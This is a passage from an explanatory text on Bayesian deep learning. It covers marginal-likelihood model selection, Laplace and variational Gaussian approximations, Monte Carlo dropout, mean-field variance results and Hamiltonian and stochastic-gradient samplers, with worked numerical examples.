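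γ = k − Σ τ_j² / s²

s² = Σ ŵ_j² / γ

σ² = Σ (y_i − f(x_i))² / (n − γ)

Here τ_j² is the posterior variance of weight j, and γ counts the weights that the data determine well. A weight with a posterior much narrower than its prior adds nearly 1 to γ, while a weight that the data do not affect adds 0. Dividing by n − γ accounts for the noise that those weights have fitted.

The procedure alternates between training the network and updating s and σ. In the one-weight example with σ fixed at 1, starting from s = 10, the first three updates give 1.99, 1.79 and 1.75, close to the exact answer of 1.73. The procedure produces a single value for each hyperparameter (a setting of the model that is not itself a weight), so it leaves out any remaining uncertainty about these values. Integrating out the noise level, as Neal does, avoids this but takes more computation.

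### Counting weights and the learning coefficient

As the number of examples grows, the posterior width of each weight in a regular model shrinks like 1/√n. The log of the Occam factor therefore falls by about (k/2) log n. Keeping only this term and the best fit gives the Bayesian information criterion, or BIC:

log p(D | M) ≈ log p(D | ŵ) − (k/2) log n

This penalty is far too large for networks with many weights. For a ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights and 50,000 training images, it would be about 1.46 million. A program that gives each of ten classes a probability of 0.1 has a log-likelihood of −115,000 on the same images and no weights to penalise. By this criterion, it would rank above a ResNet-20 that classified every image perfectly.

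The derivation fails because neural networks are singular models. Watanabe's expansion covers this case:

−log p(D | M) = n L_n + λ log n − (m − 1) log log n + a remainder that stays bounded

L_n is the average negative log-likelihood at the best weights. The learning coefficient λ is the log canonical threshold described above for singular models, and m is its multiplicity. If the prior density is positive at the best weights, λ is at most k/2. A regular model has λ = k/2 and m = 1, which recovers BIC.

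In the two-weight network v tanh(ux) with a true function of zero, λ is 1/2 and m is 2. With 10,000 examples, the BIC penalty is 9.2 and Watanabe's is 2.4, so BIC understates the marginal likelihood by a factor of roughly 900, apart from the bounded remainder. A network with a huge number of weights can therefore have a reasonable marginal likelihood if the true function leaves most of them unconstrained. But λ depends on the true function, which is unknown, and theorists have exact values only for fairly simple networks.

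### Estimates for deep networks

The full Laplace estimate also becomes impractical at this size, because H for a ResNet-20 has about 73 billion entries. In *Scalable Marginal Likelihood Estimation for Model Selection in Deep Learning*, Immer, Bauer and colleagues (2021) made the estimate practical with two simplifications. They built H from the first derivatives of the network's outputs, which avoids computing second derivatives of the network. They also kept only the diagonal of H, or one block per layer that factors into two much smaller matrices.

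Training then proceeds almost as usual, except that after some initial passes through the data, the program pauses at regular intervals to estimate the marginal likelihood and take a few gradient steps on the prior variance of each layer and the noise level or softmax temperature. After training, the estimate ranks the architectures. The formula assumes that the weights are at a peak of the posterior, which is false during training, but correcting for this gave poor results.

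Immer and colleagues compared about 40 networks on each of several data sets and found that those with higher estimated marginal likelihoods tended to have higher test accuracy. Among networks with similar accuracy, the smaller ones tended to have higher estimates. Although the approximation is crude, the method overall did as well as cross-validation (repeated training with different parts of the data held out) or better.

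### Whether a high marginal likelihood predicts good generalisation

In *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022), Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues accept the marginal likelihood as a test of fixed hypotheses. Their example is general relativity, which made a narrow and correct prediction about Mercury's orbit. But they argue that the marginal likelihood measures how likely the prior was to generate the training data, whereas someone choosing a network wants to know how well the posterior will predict new data.

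The product rule makes the difference visible:

log p(D | M) = Σ log p(D_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1}, M)

Each term measures how well the model predicts one example from those before it. The early terms count as much as the late ones, although only the late ones resemble predictions from a trained network. Suppose that in the one-weight example we make a second observation, again y = 2 at x = 1. The prior with s = √3 gave the first observation a density about 300 times higher than the prior with s = 1,000. For the second observation, the densities are 0.281 and 0.282. The two models now predict almost equally well, but the factor of 300 remains in the ratio of their marginal likelihoods, however many observations follow.

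A model that predicts the early points poorly can have a lower marginal likelihood than a rival even if it goes on to predict new points better. Lotfi and colleagues generated 100 noisy points from a sum of sine and cosine waves with nine frequencies, and compared a model with all nine against a model with only the first three. The larger model predicted new points better once it had seen about 50. But the log marginal likelihood was 53.8 for the small model and 28.9 for the large one, odds of about 65 billion to one in favor of the small model, whose marginal likelihood remained higher until there were 297 points.

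The prior is partly at fault. The true coefficients shrank quickly as frequency increased, but the large model's prior gave them all the same variance. When the prior's variances shrank to match, the nine-frequency model had a high marginal likelihood and predicted well. MacKay had recommended looking for a better model when the evidence and test error match poorly, and he found that giving each layer its own prior scale improved both. Lotfi and colleagues reply that people compare models precisely when they don't know which prior is good, and that a wider search has its own risks.

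That danger is overfitting. If we tune the prior's mean as well as its width in the one-weight example, the best choice is a spike at w = 2. Its marginal likelihood is 0.399, more than three times the previous best, and it leaves no uncertainty about w after one noisy observation. Lotfi and colleagues produced the same failure in a Gaussian process by using a small neural network as its prior mean and training that network to maximize the marginal likelihood. The predictions were wrong and very confident away from the training data.

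"Empirical Bayes" usually means choosing a few hyperparameters by the marginal likelihood, but some methods use the name more loosely. In *Specifying Weight Priors in Bayesian Deep Neural Networks with Empirical Bayes*, Krishnan, Subedar and Tickoo (2019) first train an ordinary network and then centre the prior on its weights. For a large video classifier, mean-field variational inference had failed to converge, and this prior raised its accuracy from 0.029 to 0.867, compared with 0.851 for the ordinary network. But the prior has as many fitted means as there are weights, so a high marginal likelihood under it would be no evidence of good generalisation.

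### The test on image classifiers

Lotfi and colleagues also repeated the architecture ranking with 25 convolutional networks and ResNets, following the set-up of Immer and colleagues. With a narrow prior (variance 0.01), the estimated marginal likelihood and the test accuracy were positively correlated. As they widened the prior to variances of 10 and 1,000, the correlation became increasingly negative, although accuracy hardly changed. Learning a separate prior scale for each layer made the correlation positive again, but learning one scale for the whole network was not enough to do so within the convolutional group.

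This experiment tests the Laplace estimate as much as the marginal likelihood. The estimate measures the volume of only one peak. A network with ten tanh units has about 3.7 billion copies of that peak, so the estimate misses a term of 22 in the logarithm. With 128 units, it misses 585. Because the error grows with the size of the network, it distorts comparisons between architectures. The example with waves is better evidence against the marginal likelihood because its calculation was exact.

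Their argument that the log marginal likelihood ignores the benefit of averaging different functions is less convincing. They base it on the fact that the log marginal likelihood equals the average training log-likelihood of single posterior draws minus the KL divergence from the posterior to the prior. But it also exactly equals the sum over examples given above, in which every term scores an averaged prediction.

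### The conditional version and the replies

As a partial remedy, Lotfi and colleagues drop the early terms and keep only

Σ log p(D_i | D_1, …, D_{i−1}, M), with i running from r to n

For neural networks, they fitted the posterior on 80 per cent of the training data, used 5 per cent to rescale its width and scored the joint prediction for the remaining 15 per cent. This conditional marginal likelihood correlated positively with test accuracy under both narrow and wide priors, although the largest convolutional networks were outliers because they were poorly calibrated. It also gave better results than the full marginal likelihood for learning the kernels of Gaussian processes from small data sets. However, it does not prevent overfitting when many hyperparameters are tuned. It is also similar to ordinary validation, and the validation loss of the averaged predictions correlated with test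 accuracy about as well.

Kirsch (2023), in *Bayesian Model Selection*, shows that the conditional version can fail too. One model may have a prior that conflicts with the data but be able to approximate the truth well, while a second has a suitable prior but a worse best fit. If the retained terms begin before the first model's predictions have caught up, their sum can still favour the second. Kirsch adds that avoiding this problem can take a lot of data.

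Arbel and colleagues defend the full marginal likelihood with PAC-Bayes theory, which bounds the expected test loss of a random draw from the posterior. For some losses, a higher marginal likelihood gives a better bound. Lotfi and colleagues answer that the guarantee requires a model fixed before seeing the data. Comparing several models adds the logarithm of their number to the complexity penalty, and a continuous search compares infinitely many. The added penalty is small for a few hyperparameters, since a grid of 1,000 values for each of two adds 13.8. It becomes serious with thousands of hyperparameters, which fits the pattern of successes and failures above.

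Another defence of the marginal likelihood concerns data unlike the training set. *Cross-Validation vs Bayesian Model Comparison* points out that two models can make similar predictions on the training distribution and different ones elsewhere. Validation data from the training distribution can barely distinguish them, but the marginal likelihood may do so if the training data contain relevant evidence. This is an advantage in principle, but it depends on priors that express actual knowledge, which the usual Gaussian prior on each weight does not.

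### Learning hyperparameters with a variational bound

Variational inference offers a cheaper substitute for the Laplace estimate. For any distribution q over the weights,

log p(D | M) ≥ E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ p(w))

The right-hand side is the evidence lower bound, or ELBO, and one can maximise it over q and the hyperparameters together. Charles Blundell and colleagues tried this in 2015 and reported worse results. *Learning Hyperparameters via a Data-Emphasized Variational Objective* (Harvey, Petrov and Hughes, 2025) explains why this happens when q is a Gaussian with the same variance for every weight and the weights far outnumber the examples.

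In a linear model, n examples can narrow the posterior in at most n directions, and it stays as wide as the prior in all the others. If q has a single variance shared by all the weights, the best value is close to the prior variance, because the other directions outnumber the informed ones. With 20 examples, σ = 0.5, a prior variance of 1 and features scaled to give the function a variance of about 1, the best shared variance is 0.93 for 1,024 weights and 0.9999 for a million. The weights are then almost as noisy as under the prior, and the excess noise ruins the fit. This problem comes from the simple form of q and would not arise with the exact marginal likelihood.

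Their remedy is to multiply the likelihood term by k/n, the number of weights per example. In the linear example, the best variance is then 0.2 for any number of weights. The prior variance s² also has a simple update, the average of ŵ_j² + τ_j² over the weights, where ŵ_j is now the mean under q. This is MacKay's equation for s² rearranged.

When a pretrained ResNet-50 was adapted to 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, the distribution that maximised the ordinary bound classified 28.6 per cent of the test images correctly, while the one that maximised the reweighted bound classified 87.3 per cent correctly. With all 50,000 images, learning the hyperparameters this way took 2.2 hours, compared with 4.7 hours for the method of Immer and colleagues and 88.5 hours for a grid search. Its accuracy was similar to that of the grid search.

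The reweighted objective is a bound on the marginal likelihood of a data set in which every example occurs k/n times, not of the actual data. For a network with over a million weights and 1,000 images, that means more than 1,000 copies of each image. As one would expect, the fitted distribution was too confident far from the data in a regression test. Harvey and colleagues' method is a fast and accurate way to tune a classifier, but the spread of the fitted distribution is hard to defend as a measure of the uncertainty about the weights given 1,000 images.

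## Gaussian approximations to the posterior

The exact posterior over a network's weights can't be computed, so researchers often replace it with a Gaussian q(w), which is easy to store, sample from and average over. The Laplace approximation builds this Gaussian around the weights of a trained network. Variational inference adjusts the mean and spread of q during training to match the posterior as closely as possible, which requires a measure of how far apart two distributions are.

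### KL divergence

The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL(q ‖ p) = ∫ q(w) log( q(w) / p(w) ) dw

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(q‖p) is the average, over draws from q, of the log density under q minus the log density under p. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Swapping q and p generally changes its value. For two Gaussians with the same mean, where q has standard deviation τ and p has standard deviation s, the divergence is log(s/τ) + τ²/(2s²) − ½. It equals 0.32 if q is half as wide as p and 0.81 if q is twice as wide.

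Variational inference minimises KL(q ‖ p(w | D)), with q first because the divergence is then an average over q, which is easy to sample. The reverse order would require samples from the posterior itself. With q first, the divergence is large when q puts density where the posterior has almost none, but leaving out part of the posterior adds little. If the posterior has two identical, well-separated peaks, a q that matches one of them exactly has a divergence of log 2, or about 0.69, whatever the distance between them. A single Gaussian that covers both has a much larger divergence, so the fitted q usually covers only one. Missing the other peak is harmless if it is a copy that computes the same function, but not if it computes a different one.

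### The Laplace approximation

Daxberger, Kristiadi and colleagues (2021), in *Laplace Redux*, describe the Laplace approximation in three steps. The first is ordinary training with weight decay, which gives (approximately) the MAP estimate ŵ. The second is to approximate the energy near ŵ by a quadratic. The slope there is zero, so

U(w) ≈ U(ŵ) + ½ (w − ŵ)ᵀ H (w − ŵ)

where H is the same matrix of second derivatives as in MacKay's estimate of the marginal likelihood. Since the posterior is proportional to exp(−U), this makes it a Gaussian with mean ŵ and covariance H⁻¹. The third step is to average predictions over that Gaussian. In the one-weight network with a single observation, H is 1/0.25 + 1 = 5, which gives the exact posterior variance of 0.2. Because the first step is ordinary training, one can also apply the method to a network that somebody else trained.

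Computing H is the difficult part. For each example, the chain rule splits the second derivatives of the loss into two terms. One multiplies the prediction error by the second derivatives of the network's output, which are expensive to compute and can make H describe a saddle instead of a bowl. The other needs only first derivatives. The generalised Gauss-Newton approximation keeps only the second term:

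H ≈ Σ J(x_i)ᵀ Λ_i J(x_i) + I/s²

J(x_i) contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights, and Λ_i is the curvature of the loss with respect to the outputs. With Gaussian noise, Λ_i is 1/σ². For a two-class network with one output, it is p(1 − p), where p is the predicted probability of one class. This is 0.25 at p = 0.5 and about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so examples the network already classifies confidently do little to narrow the Gaussian.

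Even this matrix is too large to store, so practitioners use the two simplifications from the previous section. For a layer with 512 inputs and 512 outputs, the diagonal requires only 262,144 numbers but discards every correlation. The version with two smaller matrices per layer, called the Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC), requires 524,288 numbers and retains some of the correlations. A third option is to apply the method only to the last layer and hold the others fixed.

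In their benchmarks, Daxberger and colleagues found that diagonal approximations did much worse than KFAC. For networks that were already trained, applying the approximation to only the last layer typically worked better than applying it to all the weights. It also took barely longer than an ordinary network, while ensembles, variational inference and a sampler took two to five times as long. However, as Gillis and Trappenberg point out, the last-layer version ignores uncertainty about the features the earlier layers compute.

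### Why the linearised network predicts better

The obvious way to predict, drawing weights from the Gaussian and running the network with each draw, can fail badly. Suppose the network is f(x) = w1w2x, both weights have standard normal priors, and there are enough data to fix the product w1w2 at 1. The exact posterior then lies along the curve w1w2 = 1 and predicts 1 at x = 1. One MAP estimate is (1, 1), where the Gauss-Newton Gaussian lies along the tangent to the curve. Its draws have the form (1 + u, 1 − u), where u has variance ½. At x = 1 the network outputs 1 − u² for each draw, so the average prediction is 0.5 instead of 1. Using the exact second derivatives halves the variance of u, which raises the average only to 0.75.

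The remedy is to replace the network by its linear approximation around ŵ:

f_lin(x, w) = f(x, ŵ) + J(x)(w − ŵ)

In the example, f_lin at x = 1 is w1 + w2 − 1, which equals 1 for every draw. f_lin is linear in the weights but can still be a complicated function of x.

Immer, Korzepa and Bauer (2020), in *Improving predictions of Bayesian neural nets via local linearization*, explain why this works. Dropping the second derivatives of the network is equivalent to assuming the network is linear in its weights. The resulting Gaussian is therefore an approximate posterior for the linearised network, and using it with the original network mixes two models. The table shows their results for a convolutional network on CIFAR-10. The two Laplace rows use the same kind of Gaussian posterior.

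| Prediction | Accuracy | Log-likelihood | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 80.9% | −0.605 | 0.066 |
| Laplace, original network | 21.7% | −2.114 | 0.095 |
| Laplace, linearised network | 81.4% | −0.601 | 0.084 |

Giving each of the ten classes a probability of 0.1 every time would produce a log-likelihood of −2.303, so the original network does little better than guessing. Linearisation fixes this, but the linearised prediction is barely better than the single network's, and its calibration is worse. On a small set of handwritten digits, the linearised prediction had a log-likelihood of −0.250, well below the single network's −0.094. Linearising is clearly necessary when the Gaussian is this wide, but these results are weak evidence that the Laplace approximation improves predictions on familiar data.

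Linearisation also makes sampling unnecessary. The output f_lin(x) is Gaussian with mean f(x, ŵ) and variance v = J(x) H⁻¹ J(x)ᵀ, so in regression the predictive variance is v + σ², where σ² is the noise variance. For two classes, a standard approximation divides the mean output by √(1 + πv/8) before converting it to a probability. A mean output of 3 gives a probability of 0.95 if v = 0 and 0.79 if v = 10. As v grows, the probability moves towards 0.5 without crossing it, so the predicted class does not change.

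### Variational inference and the mean-field family

Variational inference has to minimise the KL divergence from q to a posterior whose density nobody can compute. Substituting Bayes' rule for the posterior solves this problem:

KL(q ‖ p(w | D)) = E_q[ log q(w) − log p(w) − log p(D | w) ] + log p(D)

Rearranging gives

log p(D) = { E_q[ log p(D | w) ] − KL(q ‖ p(w)) } + KL(q ‖ p(w | D))

The expression in braces is the evidence lower bound (ELBO) from the previous section. It is a lower bound because the last term cannot be negative. The left-hand side does not depend on q, so any change to q that raises the bound lowers the divergence from the posterior by the same amount. The bound contains only the likelihood, the prior and q.

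In the one-weight network with a single observation, log p(D) is −1.287. If q has the correct mean of 0.64 but half the correct standard deviation, the expected log-likelihood is −0.377 and the divergence from the prior is 1.228, so the bound is −1.605. The gap of 0.318 between the bound and log p(D) is the divergence calculated above for a Gaussian half as wide as its target.

A Gaussian with all its correlations would need about 36 billion covariances for a ResNet-20 with 270,000 weights. The mean-field family avoids this by making the weights independent, each with its own mean μ_j and standard deviation τ_j, which takes only 540,000 numbers. If the posterior is itself a Gaussian with covariance H⁻¹, the best mean-field fit has the correct means and

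τ_j² = 1 / H_jj

This is the variance that weight j would have if all the other weights were known. The correct variance is the jth diagonal entry of H⁻¹, which is never smaller and can be much larger.

### Bayes by Backprop and IVON

Blundell, Cornebise and colleagues (2015), in *Weight Uncertainty in Neural Networks*, fit the mean-field family with ordinary training tools. Their method, Bayes by Backprop, writes each weight as

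w_j = μ_j + τ_j ε_j

where ε_j is a standard normal random number. Each training step draws new values of ε, computes the weights, and runs backpropagation (the standard procedure for finding the slope of the loss with respect to each weight). The same slope serves to update both μ_j and τ_j, except that for τ_j the program first multiplies it by ε_j. Further terms come from the prior and from q. To keep τ_j positive, the program stores a number ρ_j and sets τ_j = log(1 + exp(ρ_j)). The method doubles the number of adjustable quantities.

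These updates make τ_j depend on the curvature of the energy. If the energy rises on both sides of μ_j, its slope tends to have the same sign as ε_j, so their product is positive on average and the update shrinks τ_j. The KL term contains −log τ_j, which increases τ_j. These two effects balance when τ_j² is 1 divided by the average curvature under q. The diagonal Laplace approximation uses the same formula, but with the curvature only at the peak.

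Bayes by Backprop did about as well as dropout on handwritten digits, but it has not scaled easily to large networks, partly because its random draws make the slopes noisy. Shen, Daheim and colleagues (2024), in *Variational Learning is Effective for Large Deep Networks*, instead estimate the curvature directly. Their optimiser, IVON (Improved Variational Online Newton), draws weights from q, finds the slope g_j of the average loss per example, and computes

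ĥ_j = g_j (w_j − μ_j) / τ_j²

If the loss is a quadratic with curvature h and its minimum at μ_j, then g_j = h(w_j − μ_j) and ĥ_j = h ε_j², which equals h on average. A running average h_j smooths these noisy estimates, and a correction term stops the variance from becoming negative. With ḡ_j for the running average of the slopes, α for the step size and δ for the weight decay, the updates are

μ_j ← μ_j − α (ḡ_j + δ μ_j) / (h_j + δ)

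τ_j² = 1 / ( n (h_j + δ) )

Each step requires nearly the same amount of computation as one with Adam, a standard optimiser. Shen and colleagues trained a version of the language model GPT-2 with 773 million weights from scratch and reached a perplexity of 12.6, compared with 13.0 for AdamW, a variant of Adam. Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-likelihood per token, so lower is better. On ImageNet, a ResNet-50 reached 77.5 per cent accuracy when they averaged its predictions over 64 draws of the weights from q, compared with 76.6 per cent for ordinary stochastic gradient descent. Using the means alone gave 77.3 per cent, so most of the gain in accuracy came from training with noisy weights rather than from averaging predictions. Averaging did more for calibration, cutting the calibration error of a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 from 0.152 to 0.021.

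A newer comparison, *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026), is less favourable. It tested seven approximations on three image datasets, and Bayes by Backprop and IVON were consistently the weakest, even with the artificial sharpening of the posterior that suited each best. Cheng and colleagues did little tuning and chose settings by accuracy, so their results probably show how the methods perform with modest effort rather than at their best.

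### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout switches off hidden units at random during training, with fresh random choices for every example, to reduce overfitting. Practitioners normally turn it off for prediction. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Bayesian Convolutional Neural Networks with Bernoulli Approximate Variational Inference*, leave it on, run the network many times on the same input and average the predictions. In their variational interpretation, a draw from q is the learned weights with all the outgoing weights of randomly chosen units set to zero. The method is popular largely because it needs no extra weights and no change to a network that already uses dropout.

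The variational interpretation is technically flawed because the training objective is not strictly an ELBO. This q gives positive probability to weights of exactly zero, while a Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single value, so the KL divergence from q to the prior is infinite.

The spread of q is a more practical problem. Suppose the network is f(x) = wx, every input is 1, the outputs average 0.8, and dropout sets w to zero half the time. Ignoring weight decay, the average squared error is lowest when the learned weight is 0.8, so the output is 0 or 0.8 with equal probability. Its standard deviation is 0.4 whether the network is trained on ten examples or a million. With the earlier noise and prior, the exact posterior's standard deviation would be 0.0005 after a million examples. A network with many units can reduce this variation by spreading a feature over several of them,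 but the dropout rate still directly affects the result. Gillis and Trappenberg note that this one setting controls both the strength of the regularisation and the size of the reported uncertainty.

### Whether mean-field inference is overconfident

Mean-field inference can overestimate the variance of predictions, even though it underestimates the variances of the individual weights, which has given it a reputation for overconfidence. Odgers, Riegler and colleagues (2026) show this in *Gaussian Mean Field Variational Inference can Overestimate Predictive Variance*. They study Bayesian linear regression, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs and both the exact posterior and the best mean-field fit have formulas.

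Suppose a model has two weights and no bias, so that f(x) = w1x1 + w2x2, and the prior variance of each weight and the noise variance are both 1. If five training inputs are at (1, 1) and five are at (−1, −1), the matrix H has 11 in each diagonal entry and 10 in each off-diagonal entry.

| | Exact posterior | Mean-field |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of each weight | 0.52 | 0.09 |
| Correlation between the weights | −0.91 | 0 |
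| Variance of f at (1, 1) | 0.095 | 0.18 |
| Variance of f at (1, −1) | 2 | 0.18 |

The data determine the sum w1 + w2 well but provide no information about the difference w1 − w2. In the exact posterior, each weight is therefore quite uncertain, but an error in one nearly cancels an error in the other at (1, 1). The mean-field approximation treats the weights as independent, so their errors cannot cancel systematically. Its variance at (1, 1) is almost twice the correct value, even though its variance for each weight is less than a fifth of the correct value. At (1, −1), the exact variance is still 2, as it was under the prior, and the mean-field variance is one eleventh of that.

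The theorem of Odgers and colleagues states that the average predictive variance at the training inputs is at least as large under the mean-field fit as under the exact posterior. The proof calculates this average for both distributions and gets the same formula:

average variance = (σ²/n) · (k − T/s²)

Here k is the number of weights and T is the sum of their variances. In the example, T is 1.05 for the exact posterior and 0.18 for the mean-field fit, which gives the table's values of 0.095 and 0.18. The mean-field fit never has a larger T than the exact posterior. When it understates the variance of the weights, it therefore overstates the average variance at the training inputs.

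The theorem assumes an output that is linear in the weights, Gaussian noise of known size, and an independent Gaussian prior with the same variance for every weight. It also assumes that the optimiser finds the best mean-field fit. The result holds on average over the training inputs, so the variance can still be too small at some of them. The result carries over to new inputs only if they resemble the training inputs.

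The excess can be very large when there are many weights. If we replace the two coordinates in the example with 1,024 equal ones and keep the length of each input the same, the exact variance at a training input is still 0.095, but the mean-field variance rises to 1.96, close to the prior value of 2. The data constrain only one direction in weight space, and each weight contributes only a tiny part of that direction, so the mean-field fit is barely narrower than the prior. Harvey and colleagues found a similar failure when all the weights share one variance, but in this example it occurs even though each weight has its own.

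Odgers and colleagues also ran experiments beyond this extreme case. They fitted a curve with 16 and then 1,024 fixed bump-shaped functions, a model that is still linear in its weights. The exact posterior gave nearly the same predictions both times, but the mean-field uncertainty was about right with 16 functions and far too large with 1,024. On real regression data with 500 such functions, narrowing the mean-field posterior brought its predictions closer to the exact ones for inputs like the training data. Unusual inputs needed less narrowing, and often needed widening instead. For neural networks, they offer only preliminary evidence. They trained two networks on a sine curve with IVON, and the one with layers of 512 units had much wider error bars around the data than the one with layers of 16. This agrees with the theory, but they did not compare either network with its exact posterior.

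### Uncertainty between clusters of data

Earlier work had found mean-field inference overconfident in the gaps between clusters of training inputs. Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved a limit on the output variance of ReLU networks with one hidden layer. The limit applies to three inputs on a line through the origin, where two are on opposite sides of the origin and the third is closer to it than either. Under any mean-field Gaussian, the output variance at the third input is at most the sum of the variances at the other two. If the standard deviation is 0.1 at each of two clusters, it can be at most about 0.14 at such a point between them, however far apart the clusters are.

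Independence is again responsible. For fixed hidden units, the variance of the output is a sum over the units,

Var[f(x)] = Σ_j Var[v_j] h_j(x)² + Var[b]

and each term is a convex function of x, so the sum cannot be small at both ends of a line and large in the middle. Correlated output weights would add negative terms that could cancel the variance at the data and leave it large in the gap. Monte Carlo dropout has an even stricter limit in these networks, because its variance is convex everywhere if the inputs themselves are not subject to dropout.

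To check that the approximation was at fault, Foong and colleagues compared several methods on two clusters of points, using 50 hidden units. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and the matching infinite-width Gaussian process gave almost identical results, with much more uncertainty between the clusters than at them. Mean-field inference and Monte Carlo dropout gave predictions that were no more uncertain between the clusters than at them.

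The limit does not apply to deeper networks. Foong and colleagues proved that with two hidden layers and enough units, a mean-field Gaussian can approximate any continuous mean and variance functions as closely as desired. In *Liberty or Depth*, Farquhar, Smith and Gal (2020) explain how depth can make up for the lack of correlation between weights. Suppose an input weight a feeds two output weights, fixed at 1 and −1. The products are a and −a, which are perfectly negatively correlated although the weights are independent. Farquhar and colleagues proved that in a linear network with at least three layers of weights, independent weights can produce correlations between every pair of entries in the combined weight matrix. They conclude that one can use a deeper mean-field network instead of modelling correlations in a shallow one.

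These results prove that good mean-field distributions exist, but do not prove that maximising the ELBO will find them. Farquhar and colleagues also do not show that depth can reproduce every possible set of correlations. In Foong and colleagues' experiments on small, low-dimensional data sets, deeper networks could still be overconfident between clusters. In *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks*, a 2022 thesis, a mean-field network with three layers of 100 units showed considerable uncertainty in the gap, but less than Hamiltonian Monte Carlo did. Depth therefore seems to reduce the problem but not fully solve it, at least in cases small enough for researchers to check.

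Extra width can make a mean-field approximation worse, even though the existence proofs require it. In *Wide mean-field Bayesian neural networks ignore the data* (2022), Beau Coker and colleagues showed that the predictions of certain mean-field networks approach those of the prior as the width grows, even at inputs like the training data. The regression with 1,024 weights showed the same kind of failure.

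Despite this, IVON works well with very large networks, probably in part because its prior is narrower. Under its formula for τ_j, a weight that the data leave undetermined has a standard deviation of 1/√(nδ), which is 0.1 with a million examples and a weight decay of 0.0001. A fit that stays close to such a narrow prior adds much less noise to the predictions than one that stays close to a standard normal. However, part of IVON's confidence then comes from a prior that narrows as the number of examples grows, which is hard to interpret as a belief held before seeing them.

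## Samplers and ensembles

A sampler produces a list of weight settings to average over. It does not assume that the posterior has a particular shape, whereas a fitted Gaussian remains Gaussian however long the fitting runs. Nobody can draw independent settings from the posterior of a realistic network, so samplers use Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which builds a chain by randomly changing each setting to get the next. The rule for these changes ensures that, in the long run, the chain spends time in each region of weight space in proportion to that region's posterior probability.

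### Hamiltonian Monte Carlo

A simple rule is to change all the weights slightly at random, but the chain is then a random walk, which takes about 10,000 steps to get 100 step lengths away from where it started. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), which Neal applied to networks in 1992 under the name hybrid Monte Carlo, uses the slope of the energy U(w) to travel further. It treats w as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape of height U(w), and gives the particle a momentum m with one component per weight. The total energy is

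E(w, m) = U(w) + ½ |m|²

Each iteration begins by drawing every component of m from a standard normal distribution. The program then simulates the slide with a series of leapfrog steps of size Δ:

m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)

w ← w + Δ m

m ← m − (Δ/2) ∇U(w)

Here ∇U(w) is the list of slopes of U with respect to the weights. After the last step, the program accepts the new weights with probability

min(1, exp(E_start − E_end))

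If it rejects them, it records the old weights a second time. Either way, it then draws a new momentum and repeats the process.

The density proportional to exp(−E) is the posterior multiplied by a Gaussian for m, so ignoring m leaves the posterior. A perfect simulation would keep E constant, so the program would accept every proposal. Leapfrog steps introduce small errors in E, but the steps are reversible (reversing the final momentum and running the same steps again leads back to the start) and preserve volume, so the accept-or-reject step corrects for the errors exactly.

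In the one-weight network with a single observation, U(w) is 2.5(w − 0.64)² plus a constant, which we can ignore. Suppose the chain is at w = 0.2 and draws m = 1, which gives a total energy of 0.984. Four leapfrog steps of size 0.2 take the weight to 1.19, more than two posterior standard deviations from where it started, and the total energy to 0.997. The program accepts this move with probability 0.99. A single step of size 0.8 would take less computation but end at 1.70 with a total energy of 2.861, which lowers the acceptance probability to 0.15.

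*What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) recommends setting the length of each slide, τ (the number of steps times Δ), to πs/2, where s is the prior standard deviation of the weights. If the posterior were a Gaussian with standard deviation s in every direction, the particle would swing back and forth, and this τ would be a quarter of a full cycle. The final position would then depend only on the random momentum, not on the starting point. The real posterior is more complicated, but Izmailov and colleagues found that most weights had about the same spread under the posterior as under the prior. This fits the analysis by Kobialka and colleagues, in which the data leave individual weights of a large network almost undetermined.

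### Stochastic-gradient samplers

Every leapfrog step needs the slope of U over the whole training set. In 2011 Max Welling and Yee Whye Teh proposed a cheaper method, stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD), which uses a small random batch of examples at each step, as ordinary training does. Its update is

w ← w − η g(w) + √(2η) ξ

Here η is the step size and ξ is standard normal noise. The term g(w) estimates ∇U(w) from a minibatch of B examples, with the data terms multiplied by n/B to account for the examples left out. Without the noise, this would be ordinary stochastic gradient descent with weight decay, which settles near a minimum of the energy. The noise keeps the weights moving, and it is scaled so that their distribution approaches the posterior as η goes to zero.

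In practice the step size η is not zero, which causes two errors. In the one-weight network with 100 observations, the exact posterior standard deviation is 0.050. With η = 0.0005, the chain's standard deviation is 0.053 even if every step uses all the data, because steps of finite size overshoot. With minibatches of ten, it rises to 0.074 because the random choice of examples adds noise. The variance of the added noise ξ√(2η) is proportional to η, while that of the minibatch noise is proportional to η², so smaller steps reduce both errors. A step size ten times smaller brings the standard deviation back to 0.053, but the chain then needs about ten times as many steps to explore the same region.

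An accept-or-reject step could correct these errors, but it would require computing the likelihood of all the data, and in a large network it would reject most proposals unless the steps were tiny. *Position* (Sommer and Rügamer, 2026) defends leaving this step out, arguing that when steps are reasonably small, the step size causes smaller errors than a poor starting point and too few samples do. This is plausible, but hard to verify for large networks, where nobody knows the exact answer.

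Later methods build on SGLD. Stochastic-gradient HMC adds momentum, and friction to counteract the minibatch noise. Cyclical versions alternate between large steps, which carry the chain to a new region, and small steps, which sample within it. *Can Microcanonical Langevin Dynamics Leverage Mini-Batch Gradient Noise?* (Sommer, Diao and colleagues, 2026) studies a sampler in which the particle moves at constant speed and the slope changes only its direction. The sampler's randomness comes from the minibatches, with no artificial noise added. In theory this is harmless if the noise is equally strong in all directions, but minibatch noise rarely is. On a ten-dimensional Gaussian test problem, unequal noise raised the paper's measure of bias from 0.003 to 0.245, and rescaling each coordinate by the strength of its noise reduced it to 0.038.

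In larger networks, the sampler also diverged unless the program checked the change in total energy at every step and undid any step where the change was unusually large. This safeguard resembles the accept-or-reject step of HMC, but it does not make the sampler exact.

### HMC on 512 processors

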